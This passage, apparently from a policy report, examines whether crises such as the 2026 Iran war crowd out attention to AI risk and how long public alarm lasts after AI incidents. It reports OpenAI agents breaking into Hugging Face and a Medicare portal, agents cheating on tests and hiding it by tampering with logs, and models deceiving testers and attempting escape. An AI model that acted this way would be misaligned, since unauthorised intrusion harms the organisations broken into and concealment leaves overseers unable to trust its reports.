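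Politicians have to act before they know election results, so their expectations matter too. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, asked which issues would matter most to Americans when they voted in the midterms. Only 6% of staff put AI or data centres in their top three, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. Democratic staff were much more likely than Republican staff to include healthcare (55% and 20%), but the two groups barely differed on AI (7% and 5%).

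The staff were guessing what voters cared about, and may have cared more about AI themselves. Their guesses agree fairly well with Echelon's survey two months later, in which AI came near the bottom of voters' choices, so they do not seem to have overlooked a public demand to put AI first. If they had looked only at questions about AI, they might have expected voters to punish Congress for doing nothing about it. Since they expected people to vote on prices, they had good reason to advise their bosses to spend their time on those.

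## Whether other crises push AI risk aside

The polls don't show whether AI ranks low because prices and the Iran war have displaced it, or whether it would rank just as low in a year without a crisis. One way to find out is to look at what happens to an older problem when an unexpected crisis arrives. Saying that a crisis crowds out another problem can mean that the public worries less about it, that people and journalists pay less attention to it, or that governments do less about it.

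A crisis can reduce worry about AI, attention to it, or government work on it without reducing the other two. A war, for example, could stop people talking about AI even though they still thought it just as dangerous and a government agency kept testing models. Campaigners would have to persuade people again after each crisis that reduced worry, but if only attention had fallen, they would have to get AI back onto the agenda.

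### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber developed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Under this hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. Researchers later applied the idea to climate change. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier work by Weber and by Lorraine Whitmarsh found that the 2008 recession displaced concern about the climate, and that people expressed this as doubt about whether climate change was real or serious.

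That evidence fits the hypothesis only loosely. Running out of worry would not explain why people began to doubt the science. Recessions also last long enough that opinion about the climate may change for other reasons. The COVID-19 pandemic offered a better test because it began suddenly, frightened people in many countries, and was not caused by their existing views on the climate.

Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used the pandemic to test the hypothesis in the United States, Italy and China. They asked people how worried they were about several threats, including climate change, terrorism and economic problems, and how much attention they paid to each. They also measured attention on Twitter and in the news. As worry about COVID-19 and attention to it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate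 change did not. Data from a large group of Americans followed over time supported this result. Sisco and colleagues conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

Worry about the pandemic and worry about climate change even tended to rise together. People might have seen the two threats as related, so that fear of one reminded them of the other, but this explained only part of the pattern.

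### British and European opinion during the pandemic

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019, and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. Following the same people matters because two separate samples may differ only because different people answered. On three of the four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, which asked how serious it was for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one person in ten lowering their answer by one point. Belief that climate change was real and caused by people grew very slightly, whereas doubt had grown in the 2008 recession.

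Respondents also said whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the United Kingdom, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world, 33% chose COVID-19 and 55% chose climate change. Asking about "the future" probably favoured climate change, since many people would have expected the pandemic to end.

The survey is an imperfect test of worry, because a person can rate a problem as serious without feeling anxious about it. Evensen and colleagues recommend that future studies measure the emotion more directly. Youth climate strikes, wildfires in Australia and a British commitment to net-zero emissions came between the two surveys and could have raised concern about as much as the pandemic lowered it. Respondents who had heard about the strikes or the fires did not change their views noticeably more than others, which makes this explanation less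 likely.

*Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) uses nationally representative surveys from 28 European countries. Concern about climate change rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, including a slight rise from 2020 to 2021. People who were more afraid of COVID-19 were also more worried about the climate, which Stefkovics and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that people have a finite pool of worry.

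The steady or rising averages in these surveys are better evidence that the pandemic didn't displace worry about the climate than the correlation between the two fears is. Some people are anxious about most things, so the fears can be correlated even if one displaces the other. Suppose Anna has ten units of worry and Ben has four, all about the climate. When a pandemic arrives, each shifts half of their worry to the virus, which leaves Anna with five units for each threat and Ben with two. A researcher who surveyed them only then would find that the person more afraid of the virus was also more worried about the climate, even though both were half as worried about the climate as before.

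### How far attention fell

Attention to climate change dropped sharply over the same months. Evensen and colleagues counted about 124 million tweets sent from identifiable places in the United Kingdom. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of those sent in the year to February 2020 and in 0.064% of those sent between March and August. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5% of the later total. Adding them to the usual tweets would have lowered the share for "climate" only to about 0.143%, so most of the fall must have had another cause.

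The fall was larger on American Facebook. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) analysed all the links users shared between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of content about climate change fell by 80% as COVID-19 spread in spring 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again. The pandemic was still going on when the fires broke out, so dramatic events can evidently draw some attention back to an older problem during a crisis.

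These results make it unlikely that every new crisis reduces worry about older problems, but a war may affect worry differently than a pandemic does. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on stress among young people, describes the evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed, and cites work that found people worried less about the climate during armed conflicts.

Worry about AI may also be less settled than worry about the climate. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, since opinions tend to become more stable as people learn about a subject. Most people have been thinking about AI for only a few years. Even so, the polls show no sign that the Iran war made Americans less worried about AI. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March 2026,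 soon after the war began, and September, though it might have risen without the war.

### American disaster relief during the Olympics

Research on worry and attention does not show whether governments do less about a problem when something else is happening. The best evidence on that comes from *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007), which examines the US response to 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance provided relief in 19% of cases, and the evening news on the main American networks covered about 10%.

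In May 1999, a storm killed 278 people in India on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting extensively and did not mention the storm, and the United States sent no relief. About a year earlier, a storm had killed 250 people in India when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which made relief available.

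Two storms could differ for many reasons, and comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would be misleading, because worse disasters get more coverage and more aid, and officials who already plan to help may alert journalists. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for things that affect how much room the news has for a disaster but are unrelated to how badly its victims need help. They used the Olympic Games and what they call news pressure, the number of minutes that evening programmes gave to their top three stories. On the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, those stories averaged 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme.

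The Olympics or a murder trial in Los Angeles can't make an earthquake on another continent deadlier. Storms and floods are seasonal, as the Games are, so Eisensee and Strömberg controlled for the month and year as well as the country and type of disaster. They also checked that the number of people killed or affected was unrelated to the Games or to news pressure. If relief was still less likely when there was more competing news, the cause must have been something other than need.

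| What filled the news | Change in the chance of coverage | Change in the chance of relief | Change in relief divided by change in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 more minutes on the top three stories | −4 percentage points | −3 percentage points | 0.75 |
| The Olympic Games | −5 percentage points | −6 percentage points | 1.2 |

The last column is a rough estimate of how much coverage itself raises the chance of relief, assuming that busy news affects relief only by keeping disasters off television. A value of 0.75 means that coverage adds 75 percentage points. A probability cannot rise by more than 100 points, so the impossible value of 1.2 shows that the estimates are imprecise. When Eisensee and Strömberg used both measures together, they estimated an effect of about 68 points, with a standard error of 25.

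That large effect applies only to borderline disasters, which the networks would cover on a slow news day and leave out on a busy one. A catastrophe such as the Indian Ocean earthquake of 2004 would have received relief whatever else was on television, and many small disasters would have received none either way. Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect of coverage across all disasters is unlikely to exceed 16 points. Similarly, in the hypothetical legislature with time for five bills, a rival crisis mattered most to a problem close to the cut-off.

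Big news might also have distracted the officials themselves. To check, Eisensee and Strömberg excluded four Summer Games that had caused political disputes, and the Olympics still reduced relief by as much. They also excluded the third of disasters that came when the news was busiest, and the effect remained. Whether big news distracted officials or displaced television coverage of disasters matters for measuring television's influence, but much less for the question of crowding out. In either case, unrelated events made relief less likely for people who needed it just as badly.

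### What disaster relief can show about AI laws

An ambassador could declare a disaster alone and immediately spend up to $25,000 on relief, whereas a law requiring licences for powerful AI models would need the agreement of hundreds of people over many months. One busy week would probably make little difference to such a law, though a war lasting most of a legislative session could take up much of the time it needed. The study is therefore strong evidence that unrelated events can affect government action, but it can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be for AI.

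Delay also affects disaster relief and AI legislation differently. Flood victims need food and shelter within days, so help that a distracted official fails to send usually can't be made up later. Legislators can take up an AI bill again after a crisis. How much the delay matters depends on what AI companies do in the meantime and on whether another crisis comes before legislators return to the bill.

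Television networks were also much less likely to cover disasters that develop slowly. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that 40,000 people would have to die in a drought to give it the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one person. If editors treat AI similarly, a gradual loss of control over important systems would have to do far more damage than a sudden cyberattack to displace other news.

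Not all events compete for coverage, however. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to get coverage if the networks had reported one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days. They had expected that journalists might tire of disasters that came close together. A story about one AI system going wrong might also make editors more interested in the next, even though both would have to compete with news about a war.

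### Whether fear of extinction distracts from present harms

Concern about AI risk can also push other problems aside. Some critics argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out this argument and questions whether each step causes the next. The argument depends partly on the idea that talk of extinction produced hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the faster development then made people more afraid. However, it accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

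*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines with short opening texts about catastrophic risks from AI, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups.

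Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those too. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones whether or not they had read the headlines.

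One result did support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third, larger experiment showed no such drop. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make individuals care less about present harms.

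The participants' ratings don't measure competition for legislative time, because participants could rate every risk as highly as they liked, as people can in polls that ask about one issue at a time. Suppose a committee divides ten days of AI hearings between present harms and catastrophic risk in proportion to its members' concern about each. If they rate present harms at 8 and catastrophic risk at 2, present harms get eight days. If a campaign then raises their concern about catastrophic risk to 8, each subject gets five days. Present harms lose three days of hearings although nobody has become less concerned about them, so a survey of the members would not detect any distraction.

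The experiments were also very short. Participants answered questions after reading five headlines, whereas legislators hear from rival campaigners for years. A committee's agenda also depends on which experts it invites and what its chair wants, not just on its members' concerns. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling questions about funding or regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

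Current harms from AI could equally draw attention away from the danger of losing control of advanced systems, since a legislature that spends its hearings on mental health chatbots has fewer left for that danger. Researchers could test for competition in either direction by giving legislative aides different briefings and then asking them to divide a fixed number of hearing days among AI subjects. They could also check committee calendars to see whether hearings on one kind of harm become rarer when another is in the news.

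### News about AI during the Iran war

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 is the most obvious crisis to have competed with AI for attention that year. No known study isolates the war's effect on news coverage of AI, on hearings or on the time Congress had for AI bills.

The war dominated the news cycle in March, and CNN, MS NOW and Fox News all gained viewers from February, according to TV Insider's *CNN, MS NOW & Fox News’ Latest Ratings Show Big Swings*. GDELT Project's *A First Glimpse At A New Era In Data-Driven Journalism* counts about 897 hours (more than 37 days) of coverage of the conflict on CNN, though the count includes the shorter war of June 2025. These figures do not show what the networks would otherwise have covered. AI may have lost some airtime, but so would crime, sport and every other subject. The war also brought in extra viewers, who could have seen whatever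 AI stories remained.

Some subjects got into the news through the war. In March the most prominent news stories about climate change linked it to the fighting, according to MeCCO, a University of Colorado project that monitors climate coverage. AI had a similar way in. Pew Research Center's *Fake AI images and videos blur the reality of Iran war* describes people spreading AI-generated pictures and videos of the war on social media. Stories about these fakes count as AI coverage and may lead viewers to support labels on fake images, but they are unlikely to make anyone think about the chance of losing control of an advanced system.

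Eisensee and Strömberg's method could help test whether the fighting drew attention away from AI. The fighting paused under a ceasefire and resumed in July for reasons unrelated to AI, so researchers could compare the number of AI stories and hearings in the weeks before and after each change, while allowing for new models and AI incidents. Hearings would be harder to study than news because committees often plan them weeks ahead.

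### A postponed summit

The war's clearest effect on AI policy was on diplomacy. President Trump was due to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing on 31 March to discuss trade, defence and technology. He asked to postpone the meeting by a month so that he could stay in Washington and manage the war, according to Semafor's *Trump to postpone Xi summit over Iran war*. A summit requires the president to attend in person, even if officials and specialists can prepare for it during a war.

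The meeting took place in May, with AI on the agenda. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to resume official talks on AI governance. According to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*, Trump said he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails, but they signed nothing.

The war therefore delayed the discussion but did not prevent it. The delay may even have given AI more prominence. Just before the meeting, Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that new models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that the US Treasury secretary had warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. Nobody can know whether the two leaders would have agreed to more or less in March.

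### The war and AI bills in Congress

Congress spent some of its time on the Iran war. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that in June both chambers voted to direct the president to withdraw American forces, the first time they had agreed on such a step since the War Powers Act of 1973. By mid-July Congress had voted more than ten times on resolutions to stop the war. *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats then stopped the annual defence bill from advancing by a vote of 50 to 46. The Republican leader, John Thune, kept the option of bringing it back.

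Blocking the defence bill may have affected AI policy more than the votes on the war did. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, and anyone hoping to attach a short clause on AI to this one had to wait. The ten votes on war resolutions may not have taken many days.

AI also gained attention in Congress during the war. LaCasse reported in September, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, that members of both parties were proposing measures after several cyber incidents. Thune was also working on the safety bill that Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating, and people familiar with the talks said an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the reason. The counts of AI hearing witnesses described earlier stop at 2025, so they cannot show whether there would have been even more activity in peacetime.

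The reasons Republican leaders gave for not acting were mostly about AI itself. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump called the issue a "hoax". Both would presumably have objected just as much without the war. Roll Call reports that two senators did mention competing business. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, cited a tight timetable and other priorities, though he also saw no solution ready for a vote. Thune wondered whether the bill would make any progress "with everything going on right now", which may have included the war.

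The House was about to leave until early November, and a group of House Democrats then urged Johnson to delay the break until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. McDaniel (2026) reported on 18 September that the House had left early instead, in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI, the House went home early*. Members spent those days at home, so the war was not using them up. Staying might have achieved little anyway, because the parties had no agreed bill to vote on. The war could still have contributed to the lack of a bill if, earlier in the year, it took up time that leaders would otherwise have spent negotiating one.

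## How long alarm lasts after an AI incident

A war or an election can interrupt work on AI, but alarm may also fade even without competing news. Downs expected this to happen with many problems but did not measure how quickly. The speed matters because legislation is slow. A legislature has time to write, debate and pass a law if people stay alarmed for two years after an AI incident, but if the alarm lasts only two months, officials will probably do only what they can do at once or had already prepared.

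### Flood insurance after a flood

Some of the best measurements of fading alarm come from American flood insurance. Ordinary home insurance does not cover floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy under a federal programme. The government sets prices by risk zone and does not raise them for a community that has just flooded, so if more people buy insurance after a flood, it is probably because they have become more worried about the next one.

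Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases from 1990 to 2007 in communities across the United States, 10,841 of them according to LSE (2014). The study covered floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. After accounting for lasting differences between communities and for national trends, which communities flood in a given year is close to random, so a change in purchases after a flood is probably due to the flood.

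The number of policies per person rose by as much as 9% and then fell steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Other studies of American floods and hurricanes found increases of about 7% that disappeared within three to five years.

Homeowners learned little from each flood that they could not have known before, since most communities have decades of flood records and public maps of the areas at risk. Flood insurance purchases rose as much after less costly floods as after costly ones. They also rose, by about a third as much, in places that had not flooded but received the same local television stations as a flooded community. Distance from the water made no difference. American Economic Association (2016) takes this as a sign that the response reflected attention more than a careful reassessment of the danger.

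The decline does not have to mean that people forgot, because some residents moved away and the newcomers who replaced them had not lived through the flood. Gallagher found that purchases returned to normal faster in growing communities, and that migration could account for the observed rate of decline. Governments also have turnover. A minister who dealt with an AI incident may have moved to another department two years later, and the successor may know about the incident only from a briefing note.

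Alarm sometimes lasts longer. After Hurricane Sandy, the increase in flood insurance purchases disappeared within three years in the official flood zone but lasted a decade or more just outside it, where insurance had been much less common. Perhaps the storm changed more minds there because more people had thought they were safe. Rickard used Facebook friendship data to study people who became more aware of flooding through their friends' experiences, and found that their response was highly persistent. They were about 14 times as likely to buy insurance as to raise their house above flood level, so even lasting concern may lead mostly to the cheaper precaution.

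Gallagher suggests that multi-year or automatically renewing contracts could keep people insured after their alarm fades. Permanent agencies can similarly outlast public alarm.

### What disasters leave behind

Whether a disaster leads to lasting rules depends partly on who is ready to use it to push for them. Thomas Birkland compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Scientists and engineers who studied earthquakes were organised and came to hearings with proposals for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so discussion centred on relief for the victims. These disasters differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of organised experts, and it doesn't measure how quickly attention fades.

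Birkland also studied airport security. After the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, experts called for stricter screening, but airlines and officials carried out only some of their proposals. Congress created a federal agency to screen passengers about two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The agency was still screening them two decades later, long after terrorism had dropped to the bottom of Americans' list of most important problems.

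The response to COVID-19 suggests that governments do not always act in proportion to the harm a disaster causes. Estimates of the extra deaths from the pandemic range from 15 million to 35 million. In 2021 the Biden administration sought $30 billion to prepare the United States for future pandemics, as part of a much larger spending package. Congress passed a smaller version of the package in August 2022, as the Inflation Reduction Act, without that money, though it approved some smaller sums elsewhere. People who followed the negotiations thought the plan had enough support in the administration to get onto the agenda, but too little public support to survive when legislators had to choose what to cut.

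This is a single case with no comparison, so it can't show how much of the loss came from fading alarm and how much from the general shortage of money in the final deal. Some work also continued after attention had moved elsewhere. In May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States. Diplomats had time to keep negotiating and could finish it without the public alarm of 2020.

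### The dispute over warning shots

Many people who worry about AI risk hope for a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to alarm people but that still leaves time to respond. They disagree about whether one would help.

Some advocates of halting work on superintelligence list eight conditions for a useful warning shot. The event must be likely to happen and come early enough for people to respond. It must be vivid, sudden and unexpected, and people must believe that AI caused it. It must make them want less AI development. A workable policy must also be available, with people in a good position to argue for it.

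A pandemic started with AI's help would be vivid and sudden, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, just as scientists still have not settled where COVID-19 came from. AI companies could also argue that the world needed better AI to design vaccines. A cyberattack on essential services would raise similar difficulties, since the obvious response is to use AI for defence. How vivid it seemed would depend on its effect on daily life. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then stopped its pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. A technically more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little impression on most people abroad.

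The list probably makes success look rarer than it is. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, it would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all. But the conditions are probably not independent, since a severe event is likely to be vivid, sudden and unexpected at the same time. A very strong response to one feature might also make up for the absence of another.

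A more pessimistic argument dates from 2022. Governments had just been through a pandemic, yet they had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Few researchers do this work, and no large industry depends on it. If governments could not restrict it after millions of deaths, the argument goes, they will not restrict AI, which is worth far more money and has more abstract dangers.

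Critics replied that COVID-19 was only one example. The United States reacted forcefully to the September 11 attacks, and governments spent money on the Year 2000 computer bug and on tracking asteroids without waiting for a catastrophe. Critics also argued that a government may fail at one task and still succeed at a harder one. Others pointed out that campaigns for major laws often take six to ten years, so 2022 was early to give up. However, *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that gain-of-function research was continuing largely without restriction around the world in August 2025, though the American government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

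The supplement adds that people may get used to warnings. AI systems had already deceived their testers and tried to escape from the computers they ran on, though mostly in contrived laboratory scenarios, and the supplement describes humanity's response as "more or less, a collective shrug". It predicts that a slightly more determined escape attempt will not be news, and that a more competent one after that will seem familiar. It calls this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Most people dismissed his claim, which may have made it harder for others to raise the subject later.

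One reply from 2026 is that people do care about AI risk but have not been paying attention, or have misunderstood the danger. If so, smaller incidents, public statements by experts and job losses could all lead to action before a catastrophe. Another part of the reply is that other disasters are a poor comparison, because politicians could safely wait for those, whereas advanced AI might kill the politicians too. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one. But danger to leaders does not guarantee a lasting interest in prevention, as COVID-19 showed after it put Boris Johnson in intensive care and Donald Trump in hospital.

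If people fail to act on AI risk because they aren't paying attention, an incident should help only while they are thinking about it. If they fail to act because they don't understand the risk, its effect should last longer, since someone who has learned that an AI system can break out of a test will probably still know it a year later. Pollsters could distinguish these explanations by asking the same people, several times after an incident, what they believe AI can do and how high they rank AI among other problems.

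### An illustration: alarm that halves every three months

Suppose each AI incident adds 10 units of alarm, and alarm halves every three months. If incidents come six months apart, a quarter of the alarm is left when the next one arrives. The second incident takes the total to 12.5 and the third to 13.1. If incidents come every six weeks, about 71% is left each time, so alarm builds up much further. The level just after each incident, the peak, approaches

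peak = 10 / (1 − r)

where r is the share of alarm that survives until the next incident. With r at 0.25, peaks settle near 13. With r at 0.71, they settle near 34.

In this example, a government that acted only when alarm passed 20 would never act if incidents came twice a year. If they came every six weeks, it would act after the third, three months after the first, even if all three were equally serious.

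Suppose people get used to incidents, so that each adds 20% less alarm than the one before. If the first adds 10 units, the second adds 8 and the third 6.4.

| Alarm just after the incident | Every six months | Every six weeks | Every six months, with habituation | Every six weeks, with habituation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Second | 12.5 | 17.1 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
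| Third | 13.1 | 22.1 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| Fourth | 13.3 | 25.6 | 7.4 | 17.2 |
| Eighth | 13.3 | 32.0 | 3.1 | 11.3 |

With habituation, alarm peaks at about 17 units even when incidents come every six weeks, and the government never acts. By the eighth incident, alarm is not much higher than after the first. Each incident would have to be 25% more shocking than the last to keep adding 10 units. Campaigners who expect a steady series of incidents to build pressure are relying on weak habituation or worsening incidents.

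The results depend heavily on the rate of decay, which is invented. If alarm halved every two years instead, and nobody got used to incidents, even an incident every six months would eventually push peaks to about 63. The flood studies suggest that alarm fades over years, but renewing an insurance policy takes less effort than campaigning for a law, so political alarm may fade faster.

Some evidence suggests that people don't become habituated to repeated disasters. Gallagher found that when a second flood hit a community, flood insurance purchases rose and fell just as they had after the first. Eisensee and Strömberg found that television networks were more likely to cover a disaster soon after a similar one elsewhere. But each flood does obvious damage, whereas the reason for alarm in most AI incidents so far has been what they might lead to.

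### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models, reported a security breach. On 21 July OpenAI said that its unreleased models had caused the breach while it was testing their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026) shows that facts were still coming out two weeks later.

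The main reaction in the Senate came later still. On 10 September, 51 days after OpenAI's statement, Josh Hawley opened an investigation. His letter to OpenAI cited "new, disturbing evidence", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company had until 1 October to hand over documents and answer 16 questions (The News International, *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face*, 2026). The same day, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the access they needed to assess its models. That week Bernie Sanders also announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules.

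A new event can evidently give an old incident fresh importance, much as the Abu Ghraib photographs did for information that officials already had. Senators did more after July than during it, which is not what we would expect if alarm simply faded from the day of disclosure. Congress normally takes a break in August, which may explain part of the delay. But two days before Hawley's announcement, a researcher named Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) reports that lawmakers also appeared to be responding to his resignation.

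Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Chris Painter, head of METR, which tests AI systems, said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents for its evaluation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents found ways to cheat on the tests, then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, told the senators, "These are our warning shots."

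The incident met some of the eight conditions but not others. It was sudden, OpenAI confirmed that AI was responsible, and senators had bills ready. But it did not visibly disrupt ordinary people's lives or persuade all the senators that development should slow. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried about falling behind China. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents run out of control.

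The public's priorities hardly changed either, judging by Gallup's figures for August and September. The incident seems to have alarmed voters much less than it alarmed legislators who already followed AI.

By early December the official response in Washington was mostly letters, questions and the hearing, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to attend. Congress had not passed Sanders's bill, and it has a record of letting such efforts lapse. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but Congress did little to follow up, according to ABC News.

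A lawsuit may outlast news coverage of the Hugging Face incident, because a judge has to deal with it even after reporters have moved on, and it does not need a place on the legislative timetable as a bill does. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a Californian court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI said the case had no merit.

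### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

A less dramatic breach led to larger promises in Australia. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the first three months from emails and text messages the government released.

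| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
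| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The government publishes the terms of a rapid review |
| 10 November | The government promises new laws and a regulator |

OpenAI did not tell Australian officials about the Medicare breach for the first 83 days, so they could not have been alarmed during that time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations, while officials checked whether three other government systems had been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

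The review had a broad remit and took less than seven weeks. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) covered whether companies should have to report such incidents, how agencies should share information about them, and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter them.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It promised a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. It also agreed to consider creating an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Albanese said the direct effects of the breach had been minor but that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare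 breach* (2026).

Some of these commitments were weaker than the headlines suggested. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Australia to Mandate AI Breach Reporting, Create Regulator After OpenAI Breach* (2026) says the country will require companies to report breaches. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. The government also kept the full review secret, citing national security, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations follow from the review's findings.

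Australia may have gone further than the United States because the government was itself the victim, and because a prime minister usually has more control over legislation than any one senator. Albanese had also announced a national AI framework in July, two months before learning of the breach. The framework then covered copyright, education, the workforce and energy, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026). The incident therefore probably strengthened an existing plan and turned it towards security. A government with no plan might have expressed the same anger and produced only the review.

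By the start of December the government had set up a taskforce, finished the review and, by its own account, begun to carry out the recommendations. It had not yet introduced the law, which it planned for 2027, so legislators will debate it at least three months, and perhaps more than a year, after the public learned of the breach. The incident was still in the news on 1 December because the government had released nearly 100 pages of correspondence at a senator's request. A government's opponents can bring an incident back into the news this way whenever new documents appear, though the stories then tend to be about who knew what rather than about the risk.

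### The October disclosures and the FTC inquiry

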